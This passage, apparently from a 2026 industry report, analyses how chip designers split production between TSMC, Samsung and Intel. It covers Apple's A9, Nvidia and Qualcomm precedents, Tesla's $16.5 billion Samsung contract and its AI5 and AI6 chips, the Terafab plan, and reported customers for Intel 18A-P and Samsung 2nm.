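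The A9 shows that two foundries can supply equally fast versions of a chip, and that this can protect a product from shortages. It is weak evidence that a designer can add a second foundry quickly, because both versions were ready for the same phone launch. Public evidence does not show whether Apple also got a better price. Apple used only TSMC for its next iPhone processor, the A10.

### Nvidia's graphics chips in 2020

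In September 2020 Nvidia announced that Samsung was making the chips for its GeForce RTX 3090, 3080 and 3070 graphics cards on an 8nm process, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia confirms Samsung 8nm process for RTX 3090, RTX 3080*. TSMC made Nvidia's related professional chips on its 7nm process. Nvidia avoided paying for the same layout twice because it split its products between the two foundries instead of porting one chip. A designer short of TSMC wafers in 2026 could also send its less demanding products to another foundry.

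Nvidia advertised that its graphics chips made on Samsung's 8nm process had almost twice the performance per watt of its previous ones. The previous chips used an older process and a different architecture, so the figure does not measure how Samsung's 8nm compared with TSMC's 7nm.

Price was probably Nvidia's main reason for choosing Samsung. HWCooling's *Ampere deep dive* argued that each die cost much less on Samsung's 8nm process than it would have on 7nm, despite being larger, and that a shortage at TSMC was not the reason for Nvidia's choice. TweakTown, citing DIGITIMES, reported that Samsung had given Nvidia a considerable discount.

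But the cards were scarce. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Renews Contract with Samsung for GeForce RTX 30 Series GPUs* cites a Korea Economic Daily report of market talk that Samsung's poor yield was to blame. Demand from cryptocurrency miners and from people at home during the pandemic was also unusually high, so yield does not explain the whole shortage. Nvidia signed a second contract with Samsung anyway, which suggests that the price still made up for the problems. It returned to TSMC for its next generation in 2022.

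### Qualcomm's return to TSMC in 2022

Qualcomm provides the clearest comparison because it moved almost the same chip from Samsung to TSMC. Samsung made the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 phone processor on its 4nm process. In May 2022, Qualcomm announced the Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1, which had a new die made on TSMC's 4nm process but no new features (Smith, 2022, *Qualcomm Announces Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1*). Qualcomm raised the speed of the chip's fastest processor core by 7% and its graphics by 10%. It also claimed 30% better power efficiency at the same speed and 15% lower power use in practice.

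Independent tests gave similar results. Android Authority's *Should you buy a Snapdragon 8 Plus Gen 1 phone?* (2023) ran a demanding graphics test 20 times in a row on two OnePlus phones. The phone with the TSMC chip never dropped below 91% of its best score, while the one with the Samsung chip fell to 62% and began slowing down after about three minutes. Both reached about the same temperature. The phones were different models, so part of the gap may come from their cooling, but other phones showed the same pattern. Gwennap called the Samsung process "4nm-in-name-only" in *Dimensity 9000 now available in Plus Size*.

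Samsung's yield was also lower, at 35% compared with 70% for TSMC, according to PhoneArena's *TSMC takes another Snapdragon chip away from Samsung Foundry*. If those figures are right and the dies were about the same size, Samsung would have had to charge half as much per wafer to match TSMC's price per working chip.

Phones with the TSMC version were due in the third quarter of 2022, less than a year after Qualcomm introduced the original. The port itself may have taken longer, because Qualcomm could have started it long before the original went on sale. Qualcomm also already knew TSMC's processes. A designer new to 18A or SF2 would have neither that head start nor that familiarity.

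Qualcomm kept its next top processor at TSMC and later moved a mid-range chip there from Samsung's 4nm process, according to TechInsights' *Snapdragon 6 Gen 4* (2025). In January 2026, Deutsche Bank's analysts still named Qualcomm as one of the two chip designers most likely to choose Samsung.

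## Tesla's $16.5 billion contract with Samsung

By January 2026, Samsung had sold a large amount of its future 2nm production to Tesla, an American carmaker that designs its own AI chips.

### The filing and Musk's posts

Samsung disclosed the contract in a regulatory filing on 28 July 2025. It gave the value as 22.76 trillion won, or $16.54 billion, and described the customer only as "a global tech company", according to The Korea Times. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, soon said on X that the customer was Tesla, and Samsung amended its filing on 31 July to name the company. The companies signed the contract on 26 July, but its term runs from 24 July 2025 to 31 December 2033, according to *Samsung secures $16.5 billion chip manufacturing contract with Tesla* (2025).

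Musk added in his posts that Samsung's new plant in Taylor, Texas, would be "dedicated to making Tesla's next-generation AI6 chip". He called the $16.5 billion contract value in the filing "just the bare minimum" and forecast that actual output would probably be several times higher, according to TechRepublic's *Musk on $16.5B Samsung-Tesla Deal*.

Samsung also agreed to let Tesla help make the plant more efficient. Outlook Business reported that Musk called this "a critical point" and promised to "walk the line personally", adding that the plant was not far from his house. Customers rarely have a say in how a plant runs, because foundries usually guard the details of their processes.

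Tesla and Samsung signed the contract almost six months before the reports of January 2026, so the shortage described in those reports did not cause the deal. Samsung already made the AI4, the chip in Tesla's current cars, so the deal did not mean Tesla was leaving TSMC.

### Why both companies wanted the deal

Samsung needed a large customer for its Taylor plant, whose opening it had postponed earlier in July 2025, according to Engadget's *Samsung wins $16.5 billion deal to make Tesla's AI6 chips*. Choi (2025) reported in *Samsung wins 23 trillion-won chip deal with Tesla* that the contract was the largest Samsung's chip division had signed with a single client. Hutcheson thought Samsung needed money and needed to fix its problems with advanced processes. A customer this large helps with both, since running more wafers also improves yields.

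According to Hutcheson, Tesla needed advanced manufacturing in the United States and a competitor to keep TSMC in check. Notebookcheck's *Tesla AI6 chip on Samsung 2nm process may first go to Optimus* described the deal as partly a hedge against geopolitical tension, since most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan.

Tesla could also expect more attention from Samsung than from TSMC. It is a small customer by TSMC's standards and would have had to compete for wafers with Nvidia, Apple and the cloud companies. It was the first large customer at Samsung's Taylor plant, and Musk could negotiate a role in running the plant, which TSMC has shown no sign of offering any customer.

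### How large the contract is

The $16.5 billion contract averages just under $2 billion a year over about 8.4 years. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, according to *Taiwan Semiconductor Wants In on SpaceX's Terafab* (Duprey, 2026). At that rate, TSMC's annual revenue would be about $187 billion, and the contract's average annual value is about 1% of that.

The contract matters much more to Samsung's foundry than to Samsung as a whole. TrendForce's figures for the second quarter of 2026 imply foundry revenue of roughly $12.6 billion a year, and the contract's average of about $2 billion a year would be about 15% of that. The full contract equals 7.6% of Samsung's total 2024 sales, or about 0.9% for each year of the term.

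Tesla's payments will not be even, because Samsung's Taylor plant had made nothing for Tesla by early December 2026. Electrek reports that the contract initially secured about 16,000 wafer starts a month and that Tesla later discussed raising this to about 40,000, but Samsung has not published either number. If the plant ran at 16,000 a month from the middle of 2027 to the end of 2033, it would process about 1.25 million wafers, and $16.5 billion would come to about $13,200 per wafer. That is low for a 2nm-class wafer, so either the plant would reach 16,000 a month much later or Tesla would pay more than the $16.5 billion minimum.

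### What AI4, AI5 and AI6 do

All three chips are inference accelerators, which run AI models that have already been trained. In November 2026 Tesla published a roadmap that renamed them SI4, SI5 and SI6, with SI standing for "super intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap*. Most reports still use the older names.

| Chip | Main use | Foundry and process | State in early December 2026 |
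|---|---|---|---|
| AI4 | Self-driving software in Tesla's current cars | Samsung, 7nm-class | In use |
| AI5 | Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and data centres | TSMC, 3nm-class; Samsung, 2nm-class | Both versions taped out; Tesla expects volume production around mid-2027 |
| AI6 | Robots and data centres, possibly cars | Samsung, 2nm-class | Tape-out planned for December 2026; launch expected in 2029 or 2030 |

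The processes and the AI6 launch date come from MyDrivers' *Blueprint of Tesla's SI chips emerges* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Tom's Hardware article. It notes that Tesla's slide lists AI4 as a 5nm-class chip, apparently by mistake.

Tesla expects AI5 to perform 40 times as well as AI4. Musk attributes this to eight times the raw computing power and another factor of five from a design better suited to Tesla's software. Elsewhere he has said that AI5 has about ten times the computing power of AI4. Tesla expects AI6 to double AI5's performance, which would make it 80 times that of AI4. It has not published an absolute figure for AI4, so these multiples are hard to check. MyDrivers estimates that AI6 would carry out between 17,000 and 46,000 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's Rubin, already on sale in 2026, is rated at 50,000 trillion for inference in a low-precision number format,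 though Tesla has not said which format its own figure would use.

Tesla's plans for using the chips have changed since it signed the contract. In July 2025 TechRepublic described AI6 as the future core of Tesla's self-driving system and said it might also be used in robots and data centres. *Tesla's AI4.5 chip project reportedly cancelled* (Liu, 2026) reports that in late 2026 a car owner asked Musk whether to wait for a model with AI5. Musk replied that AI5 would go into Optimus and that cars would keep AI4, which he considered capable of driving better than a human.

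Tesla had planned to start producing AI4.5, an improved car chip with twice AI4's memory, in mid-2027. On 22 November Musk said the company had cut the planned memory from 32 to 24 gigabytes because of high prices. Less than two weeks later, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Musk had dropped the chip. According to ITHome's *Tesla reportedly cancels AI4.5 car chip over memory bandwidth* (2026), the main reason was that the chip could not move data to and from memory fast enough. Tesla is now studying what changes AI5 or AI6 would need for use in cars, which have stricter safety requirements.

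This makes it harder to predict how many wafers Tesla will need from Taylor. AI5's die is about half the largest size a lithography machine can print, or roughly 430 square millimetres, according to Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI. A wafer holds about 130 dies of that size. If Samsung's process yields 60% on a phone chip of 150 square millimetres, the same defect density would yield about 23% on a chip the size of AI5. Even at that yield, 16,000 wafers a month would supply about 5.7 million working chips a year, and Tesla sells fewer than two million cars a year. If AI6 is a similar size, Tesla would need large sales of robots, or large data centres of its own, to use the capacity it has reportedly reserved.

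### AI5 at two foundries

Tesla's AI5 chip is the clearest current example of dual sourcing at the leading edge. Tesla is having TSMC make one version with a 3nm-class process and Samsung make another with a 2nm-class process. Tesla planned both versions before either went on sale.

In April 2026, Musk announced a tape-out and thanked both foundries. Wccftech's *Tesla Pulls 2nm AI Chip Production Onto US Soil* reports that the design was ready 45 days early because Tesla had dropped some planned features, which it intends to restore in AI6. A mark on a sample that Musk showed suggests it was packaged in late March. First samples usually take at least eight weeks, so the design had probably gone to the foundry by January.

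Samsung's version of the AI5 taped out a few months after TSMC's, according to *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Shilov, 2026). A Samsung engineer revealed the tape-out on LinkedIn in July but deleted the post after the press noticed it, Nam reported. Samsung later confirmed the tape-out and called the process SF2T, according to ArenaEV. Other reports had named SF2P+ as the process for Taylor, and it is unclear whether SF2T is a version of SF2P+ adapted for Tesla.

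A gap of a few months is much shorter than the two to five years that moving a chip between foundries can take. But Tesla's engineers could prepare the two layouts largely in parallel instead of porting a finished TSMC chip, and Tesla already knew Samsung as a supplier. A designer that had planned only for TSMC would not have these advantages.

#### Whether the two versions perform alike

According to Asianet Newsable, Musk has said that each foundry translates the design "to physical form differently" but that Tesla's AI software should work identically on both versions. This is a goal, and outsiders can't verify it because neither version is in a product they could test.

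Getting the same answers from both versions of the chip is easier than matching their speed and power use. Both start from the same description of what the chip does, but speed and power use depend on the manufacturing process. Tesla can run both at a speed the slower one can sustain, in which case the better version would use less power or run cooler. A robot has to react within a fixed time, so its software has to allow for the slower chip.

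The node names do not show which version will be better, and earlier chips made by both Samsung and TSMC give mixed evidence. The two versions of Apple's A9 were almost equally fast, while Qualcomm's phone chip became much more efficient when production moved from Samsung to TSMC.

#### The state of AI5 in December 2026

Neither Samsung nor TSMC had begun volume production of AI5 by 5 December 2026. On Tesla's earnings call in July, Musk said he expected volume production around the middle of 2027 (Hwang, 2026, *Tesla to mass-produce AI5 chip in the middle of next year*). He had earlier promised samples and a small number of units in 2026. Jin expected TSMC's version to appear first (2026, *Tesla's newest chips come from Samsung and TSMC*).

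TSMC's version of AI5 depends on N3, the process in shortest supply. In November the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times reported that Global Unichip, a TSMC affiliate that helps other companies turn designs into finished chips, had won the AI5 project. *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC* (Faisal, 2026) relays the report and adds that Global Unichip was likely to give its limited N3 supply first to cloud companies, including Google. Large-scale use of AI5 in cars could then slip to 2028, though according to Musk, Tesla no longer planned to put AI5 in cars.

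Musk has said that TSMC is investing in Arizona to make Tesla's AI chips. TSMC's first N3 plant there is due to begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027, so any TSMC-made AI5 chips ready by mid-2027 would have to come from Taiwan. Samsung's version of the chip depends on its Taylor plant, which is unlikely to produce chips in useful numbers before the second half of 2027.

Tesla therefore has some protection if one foundry falls behind, but less than it would have with two working plants. If Samsung's Taylor plant is late, Tesla can ask TSMC for more N3 wafers, but TSMC is turning down requests from much larger customers. Tesla has to wait for Taylor, which has never made a chip, if TSMC supplies fewer wafers than Tesla wants.

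Making AI5 is one of the few ways Samsung can directly ease the N3 shortage for TSMC's other customers, because each AI5 chip that Samsung makes in Taylor is one that Tesla does not need from TSMC. AI6 will not ease the shortage in the near term, because Tesla never had it in production at TSMC.

### The delays to AI6

Musk has changed the plan for AI6 more than once. The contract assigned the chip to Samsung, but some months later he said that Samsung and TSMC would both make it, as they would AI5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made*. By spring 2026, he had returned AI6 to Samsung alone and assigned TSMC an improved chip, AI6.5, to be made in Arizona with a 2nm-class process. Giving each manufacturer a different chip saves Tesla from designing the same one twice, but it leaves AI6 with a single supplier.

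The expected dates for AI6 have moved later. In 2025 analysts expected mass production in 2028 and peak output from 2029 to 2032, as Notebookcheck reported, and Musk also gave a date of mid-2028. In 2026 he said that Tesla might tape out the chip that December, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's AI Hardware Push*. Electrek later reported that delays with Samsung's 2nm process were threatening the schedule. Tesla's November roadmap pointed to a launch in 2029 or 2030.

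A tape-out in December 2026 would normally lead to volume production well before 2029. The gap may mean Tesla expects several rounds of corrections, or that it has no product that needs the chip sooner. The gap also makes it doubtful that Taylor will mass-produce AI6 in the second half of 2027, as the press has reported. The product Samsung has promised a large 2nm customer for that period is more likely AI5.

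The delay also affects how much of the $16.5 billion Samsung earns each year. If only AI6 counted towards the contract and deliveries began in 2029, Tesla would spend an average of $3.3 billion a year over five years. A start in 2030 would leave four years and raise the average to about $4.1 billion. If AI5 counts too, payments could begin in 2027 and the annual average would be lower. Neither company has said publicly which chips count.

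### Terafab

In 2026 Musk's companies announced that they would also make chips themselves. Through a project called Terafab, Tesla and SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, plan to build a very large plant in Texas to supply chips for cars, robots and AI data centres in space. SpaceX has its own reasons to want more chips. Duprey notes that it spent $15.8 billion on AI computing in the second quarter of 2026, and Musk told investors he expected Nvidia to sell SpaceX only a very small share of its graphics chips the following year.

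EVWire describes early plans for Terafab's first stage, a pilot line of 3,000 wafers a month, with manufacturing possibly beginning by 2029. The pilot line would have less than a fifth of the capacity Tesla has reportedly reserved at Samsung. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein estimated that the whole project would need between $5 trillion and $13 trillion. Even the lower figure is about 80 times what TSMC planned to spend on plant and equipment in 2026, so the full project is still an ambition, with no visible source of funding.

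According to a MyDrivers report on 3 December, Musk's companies had planned mass production for the third quarter of 2028, but the project was running late and Musk had acknowledged that it might miss its target. TSMC's C.C. Wei had been sceptical from the start. *TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026) summed up his response in April as a warning that there are no shortcuts in building chip plants.

#### Intel's part

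According to *TSMC chairman insists on running Terafab* (Park, 2026), Intel announced in April 2026 that it was joining Terafab, and Lip-Bu Tan said in October that Intel would continue to work with the project. Intel would bring its 14A process and manufacturing experience that Tesla and SpaceX lack.

Terafab could give Intel the large outside user it has long sought for 14A. Intel has joined the project, but Tesla's roadmap shows no sign of a wafer order. Under that roadmap, Samsung is to make AI6 with a 2nm-class process, and MyDrivers notes that Tesla apparently does not plan to make the chip at Terafab with 14A. The first Tesla chip that could use Intel's process there would therefore come after AI6, probably in the 2030s.

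#### TSMC's condition

On TSMC's earnings call of 15 October, Wei confirmed that the company was discussing Terafab with a customer and looking at whether it could use the plant's capacity. TSMC had not publicly acknowledged the talks before, according to *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026). Wei was flexible about who would own the plant, but said it "must be run by TSMC". He stressed that the two sides had not reached a conclusion.

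Musk had taken the opposite position a week earlier, writing on X that "we will build and run the fab" and that TSMC could at most sublease part of it. On 10 October he told a gathering of Tesla fans in Austin, by video, that the chip plants he had visited did not use custom-made machines. He wanted Terafab to start with standard equipment, modify it to process more wafers, and build its own machines wherever production got stuck.

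That plan would give Musk's engineers close knowledge of how a foundry works. Park reports an industry concern that a partner could lose its know-how this way and end up training a competitor. Wei did not mention this concern on the call, but his condition would let TSMC use Musk's money and buildings while keeping control of the process. Samsung accepted some of the same risk at Taylor when it agreed to let Tesla help with efficiency. Samsung had an empty plant at the time, while TSMC was turning orders away.

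By early November, Musk may have become more willing to let TSMC run Terafab. DIGITIMES reported that TSMC might build and run the plant, according to Seyfferth (2026), in *Musk may let TSMC run Terafab after all*. Neither company had announced an agreement by 5 December. If TSMC did take over the plant, Intel could have a smaller role or none, since TSMC would have little reason to run a competitor's process.

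### What Terafab means for Tesla's reliance on Samsung

Terafab is unlikely to make Tesla less dependent on Samsung before the 2030s. Tesla's cars use AI4, which Samsung makes, and will need it for longer without AI4.5. Samsung is also one of two suppliers of AI5 and the only one on the roadmap for AI6. Karn Budhiraj, Tesla's supply chain head, said in July that Tesla would make substantial use of Samsung's plant for future projects. Bloomberg reported in April that the Terafab team had also asked Samsung for help.

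Terafab could affect orders beyond the contract's minimum more than the minimum itself. Musk has forecast output several times higher, which would require thousands more wafers a month around 2030, when he hopes to have a plant of his own. Samsung expects to begin mass production at its second Taylor plant in the same year. If TSMC were by then running a plant in Texas for Musk's companies, Samsung would no longer be his only leading-edge supplier in the state and would have to compete for the extra orders on yield and price.

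## Which other designers have signed, and which are only reported to be interested

By 5 December 2026, Tesla was the only large chip designer publicly known to have ordered 2nm-class wafers from Samsung, and no large designer had announced an order for 18A wafers from Intel. The press linked at least a dozen other companies to the two foundries during the year. Some of those links came from the companies themselves, others from news reports based on unnamed sources, and the weakest from analysts and enthusiasts.

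The table lists the best-supported cases first. An announcement does not always mean an order. Broadcom and AMD, for example, have each signed a memorandum of understanding with Samsung. Such a memorandum records what two companies intend to do but normally does not oblige either to buy anything.

| Designer | Foundry | Process | Product | Expected date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Samsung | 4nm | Groq inference chip | Second half of 2026 | Announced by Nvidia |
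| Unnamed | Intel | 18A-P | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Announced by Intel; contract signed |
| Socionext | Intel | 18A-P | New chips, type unclear | Unclear | Announced by Socionext |
| Broadcom | Samsung | 2nm and below | Wireless chips, possibly others | By 2030 | Announced by both; memorandum only |
| AMD | Samsung | Undecided | Future products | Unclear | Announced by both; agreement to hold talks |
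| Qualcomm | Samsung | 2nm | Probably a phone chip | Unclear | Talks confirmed by Qualcomm |
| Faraday | Samsung | 2nm | Custom chip for AI or high-performance computing | Unclear | Order reported by the trade press |
| Apple | Intel | 18A-P | Cheapest Mac and iPad processor | 2027 | Preliminary deal reported from sources; product and date from an analyst |
| Nvidia | Intel | 18A or 14A | Part of a future AI accelerator | 2028 | Reported from sources |
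| Google, Amazon | Samsung | 2nm | Unclear | Unclear | Interest reported from sources |
| Anthropic | Samsung | Unclear | Its own AI chip | Unclear | Reported as a possibility |
| Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Qualcomm | Intel | 14A | Unclear | 2028 or later | Named by analysts |
| Apple | Intel or Samsung | 18A-P or SF2 | A21 iPhone processor | 2027 | Enthusiast's rumour |

### The 18A-P contract of November 2026

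According to Tom's Hardware, David Zinsner told a Morgan Stanley conference in 2026 that Lip-Bu Tan had at first thought of keeping 18A mainly for Intel's own chips and offering 14A to other companies. Tan changed his mind as 18A improved and designers began to ask about 18A-P. In May he told CNBC that he expected commitments from several foundry customers in the second half of the year, according to Nenni.

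On 18 November, at the TomorrowX Summit in Austin, Texas, Tan said Intel had "just signed the first customer" for 18A. Pushkar Ranade, Intel's chief technology officer, added on X that the customer had chosen 18A-P. Park Ji-eun (2026), in *Intel secures first outside customer for 18A-P*, points out that nobody can yet judge how much revenue the contract will bring Intel, because the company has not disclosed the volume or when production will start.

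The missing name is little indication of the customer's size. Tan has "no plan to announce the customer unless the customer wants to announce it", according to OnMSFT, and he has followed that policy since he took over.

Kwon Bong-seok (2026), in *Intel secures outside customer for its 1.8nm-class 18A-P process*, argues that the contract shows the process is good enough for other companies' chips. The contract is some evidence of this. A designer that signs has seen measurements that Intel shows only under a confidentiality agreement, so its decision is better evidence than an analyst's estimate of the yield. But a buyer would be the "first customer" whether its contract covered one small chip or tens of thousands of wafers.

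Tan also said that the yield of 18A was "now at 70%" but didn't explain what he was counting, according to *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026). He was probably counting something stricter than dies without a fatal flaw, such as dies that run fast enough to sell. If he meant that 70% of dies of 100 square millimetres had no fatal flaw, the defect density would be about 0.36 per square centimetre, and only about 6% of dies of 800 square millimetres would be free of such flaws. But Intel had already put the density below 0.40 in September 2024, which implies a yield of at least 67% for the smaller die. The yield would then have barely improved in two years, which is hard to believe.

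#### How Socionext fits in

Tan called the November customer the first, although Socionext, a Japanese company that designs custom chips for other businesses, had said in August that it would use 18A-P to develop new chips. Stan notes that Intel has not explained how the November customer differs from Socionext.

Socionext may have agreed only to develop chips, while the November customer ordered production. Tan may also have been ignoring small customers. Or the two deals could be connected, since Socionext works on behalf of clients and one of them could have ordered the wafers. If Socionext and the November customer are separate, Intel has two outside users of 18A-P, which just about meets Tan's forecast of several commitments.

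### Apple

Apple is the company the press most often links to 18A-P. According to AppleInsider, a report in late 2025 suggested that Intel would make M-series processors for Macs and iPads. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, wrote in November 2025 that Apple was already working with an early 18A-P design kit. He expected Intel to ship the cheapest M-series processor starting around mid-2027 and estimated demand for it at 15 to 20 million a year.

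That would be a useful order for Intel but a small part of Apple's business. If the die measures about 150 square millimetres and 60% of the dies work, a wafer gives about 250 processors, so Apple would need 60,000 to 80,000 wafers a year, or 5,000 to 7,000 a month. Tesla has reportedly reserved more than twice as much at Samsung.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 8 May 2026 that Apple and Intel had negotiated intensively for more than a year and reached a preliminary agreement for Intel to make some of the chips in Apple's devices. Kachwala reports in *Apple, Intel have reached preliminary chip-making deal, WSJ reports* that Intel's shares rose 15% that day. They rose only 2.6% in after-hours trading when Tan announced a signed contract with an unnamed customer in November. Investors may have assumed by then that the customer was Apple, or doubted that it was anyone so large.

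According to Mion's *Apple to work with Intel on US chip design and production* (2026), President Donald Trump said on 18 June that Apple had agreed to work with Intel on designing and producing chips in the United States. Apple has designed its own processors for more than a decade, so "designing" should not be taken too literally. Trump's statement is also weaker as evidence because his government owned part of Intel and, according to a report relayed by iClarified's *Apple's Plan to Use Intel for Chip Production Came After White House* (2026), had pressed Apple to use Intel during talks about chip tariffs.

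Neither Apple nor Intel had confirmed a deal when Tan spoke in November. On the public evidence, Apple is still the most likely customer for the unnamed contract, because the reports agree on the process and describe negotiations that began early enough to produce a contract by then. "Preliminary" in May is also consistent with "just signed" in November. But Rojas reports that analysts thought the customer could also be a cloud company, and Kuo's mid-2027 date would require Apple to have finished most of the design before it signed.

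The evidence for a link to the iPhone is much weaker. Apple held early talks with both Intel and Samsung about a second source for its main processors, and its staff visited Samsung's plant in Taylor, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by TweakTown's *Apple is reportedly eyeing Intel and Samsung foundries for its A21 chips*. The A21 claim comes from Kepler, a hardware enthusiast who suggested that Apple might have another foundry make this future iPhone processor while TSMC made the version for the Pro models. TweakTown calls this a rumour. It also reports that Taylor was already making small batches of 2nm chips, although Samsung was still installing equipment there in November.

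An iPhone order would matter far more than one for Macs. Apple sold almost 250 million iPhones in 2025, and even a processor for only the cheaper models could require several times as many chips as Kuo's M-series processor. Because of that volume, Apple would also take a much greater risk by giving Intel an iPhone order than a Mac order. Unlike Samsung, Intel has never made a phone processor in volume for an outside customer.

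### Nvidia and the report of January 2026

DIGITIMES reported on 28 January 2026 that Apple and Nvidia were turning to Intel for part of their production, starting with less critical products because Intel had little experience with large outside orders. According to the report, Intel would make part of the input/output die for Nvidia's Feynman, an accelerator planned for 2028, while TSMC would still make the main processor dies. An input/output die moves data in and out of the package and gains less from the newest transistors, so a designer risks less by trying a new supplier there.

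The claim grew as other outlets repeated it. A day later, Lahiri (2026) wrote in *Why Taiwan Semiconductor's Capacity Nightmare Is Intel's Foundry Dream* that the two companies had "redirected select orders" to Intel, drawing partly on an account in the Korean newspaper Chosun Daily. If Apple and Nvidia had placed production orders for 18A in January, Tan could hardly have announced a first customer ten months later. It is more believable that they had a plan for 2028 but no contract.

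Even the plan is uncertain in Nvidia's case. A month before the DIGITIMES article, Reuters reported that Nvidia had tested 18A and then stopped moving forward with it. Both reports could be right if Nvidia rejected 18A for its current products but was still considering 18A-P or 14A for a small part of a later one. Nvidia's purchase of Intel shares did not commit it to buying wafers.

### Earlier interest in Intel that led to no volume

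Intel has announced outside customers for its advanced processes several times before. In July 2021 it named Qualcomm as a future user of 20A, the process before 18A. Intel dropped 20A in 2024 without making a Qualcomm chip on it in volume. In September 2025 Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, said Intel was not yet an option for his company.

Microsoft was next. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in February 2024 that the company had picked a chip design it planned to produce on 18A. That September, Amazon agreed to have Intel make a networking chip for AI servers on the same process. But in December 2025 Intel was still the only major user of 18A, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2025). Daniel Newman, head of the research firm Futurum Group, told CNBC that 18A had become "an internal node for now". He thought designers had invested too much in securing yield and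 capacity at TSMC to switch yet.

Tan's announcement in November 2026 that Intel had just signed its first 18A customer casts further doubt on the Microsoft plan, because it implies that Nadella's statement had not led to a production contract of the kind Tan was counting. Ranade's correction that the customer chose 18A-P could remove this doubt, since Microsoft planned to use the original 18A, but the distinction does not help in Socionext's case. Microsoft did sign an agreement with Intel that month, but for packaging. Park reports that this agreement is separate from the 18A-P contract, which leaves open whether Microsoft is also the unnamed buyer.

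Broadcom tested 18A at least twice. Its engineers concluded in 2024 that the process was not ready for high-volume production, Reuters reported that September. Tests by Broadcom and Nvidia in early 2025 led to no announced order either. An evaluation, or even a chief executive's public promise, often doesn't lead to production. But some of these failures came from early problems with the process itself, so they don't prove that 18A-P will fail too.

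### Samsung's AI chip for Nvidia and its smaller orders

Samsung already makes an AI chip for Nvidia, though Nvidia did not move it from TSMC. Groq, an American start-up, chose Samsung's 4nm process in 2023 for its next inference chip. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired many of its engineers, in a deal reported to be worth about $20 billion. At Nvidia's conference in March 2026, Jensen Huang thanked Samsung for making the resulting chip and said shipments would probably begin in the third quarter.

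Nvidia therefore inherited Samsung as a supplier, and the chip does not test Samsung's 2nm process. It still reduces demand on TSMC somewhat, because it keeps its working data in memory on the die and so needs neither N3 wafers nor the stacks of memory that CoWoS packaging connects. Samsung would like more of this business. Its chip chief, Jun Young-hyun, said in June that he had discussed further foundry cooperation with Huang, according to Reuters' *Samsung, Broadcom sign $200b AI chip deal* (2026), but neither company announced a 2nm order.

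According to *Samsung secures Faraday 2nm ASIC order, broadening AI and HPC footprint* (Chen, 2026), Samsung won a 2nm order in October from Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for others. The order takes Samsung's process beyond phones into cloud AI and high-performance computing. Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, had announced a similar 2nm order in July 2024. Customers like these give Samsung practice with larger and more complicated chips, but they buy far fewer wafers than Nvidia or Apple.

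Lists of Samsung's 2nm partners sometimes also include Arm, whose processor designs are in nearly all phone chips. The two companies said in February 2024 that they would tune Arm's processor cores for Samsung's gate-all-around transistors. This makes it easier for other designers to use the process, but the agreement was not an order for wafers.

### Broadcom's memorandum with Samsung

Samsung and Broadcom signed a memorandum on 25 July 2026 at an AI summit that South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, hosted in San Francisco. In a press release that TelecomTV published as *Samsung Electronics and Broadcom expand strategic collaboration across memory and foundry tech*, the companies said they expected their cooperation in memory and foundry work to exceed $200 billion over the five years to 2030. That is the largest figure in any of these announcements.

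The press release describes a memorandum and an estimate. Bloomberg's *Samsung wins $200 billion order to supply chips to Broadcom* (Kim, 2026) calls the deal a "contract worth more than $200 billion to make chips for Broadcom", which suggests an order about twelve times the size of Tesla's. Five days after the ceremony, Samsung foundry executive Sukchae Kang told investors that the company was still in talks with Broadcom and other large customers about several projects, according to *Samsung foundry to double 2nm design wins in 2026 on Broadcom talks* (Chen, 2026). In October, Liang still called Broadcom's 2nm orders "potential".

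If Broadcom ever spends the money, most of it would have to go on memory. The estimated spending averages $40 billion a year, while Samsung's whole foundry business was earning about $12.6 billion a year in mid-2026. Samsung could not expand its foundry output enough to supply even half of the total by 2030, because trial production at the second Taylor plant is not due until 2029.

Accounts differ on what Samsung's foundry would make. Verdict mentions chips from Broadcom's wireless broadband business, which is best known for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth parts in phones, and links AI accelerators to the memory half of the plan. The Next Web's *Samsung signs a $200 billion chip deal with Broadcom* says the memory, 2nm manufacturing and packaging are all for AI accelerators. The difference matters to the shortage because Broadcom orders Google's TPUs from TSMC. Moving wireless chips to Samsung would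 free some TSMC wafers, but moving a TPU would free many more of the scarce N3 wafers.

### AMD, Qualcomm and the cloud companies

AMD's memorandum with Samsung, signed on 18 March 2026, is more tentative. Its firm terms cover memory for AMD's next AI accelerator and server processors. On manufacturing, the two companies will only "discuss opportunities for foundry partnership" (AMD, 2026). The announcement still confirms that AMD was willing to make its talks with Samsung public, which an analyst's note could not establish.

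In January, Amon told The Korea Economic Daily that Qualcomm had begun talks with Samsung about 2nm production and had completed the design work. Finishing a design takes costly engineering work, so this is stronger evidence than an evaluation. It doesn't show how many wafers Qualcomm will buy or whether TSMC will also make a version of the chip. Qualcomm had good reason to keep TSMC involved after its experience with the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1.

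In June Nikkei Asia reported that Samsung had either received orders from Google, Nvidia, Tesla, AMD and the Chinese carmaker BYD or was negotiating with them. That wording doesn't distinguish companies that had signed from those still in talks. The headline of TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* left out the negotiations and called Nvidia, Tesla and Qualcomm "new clients". But Samsung had made chips for all three before, and Tesla's contract was almost a year old.

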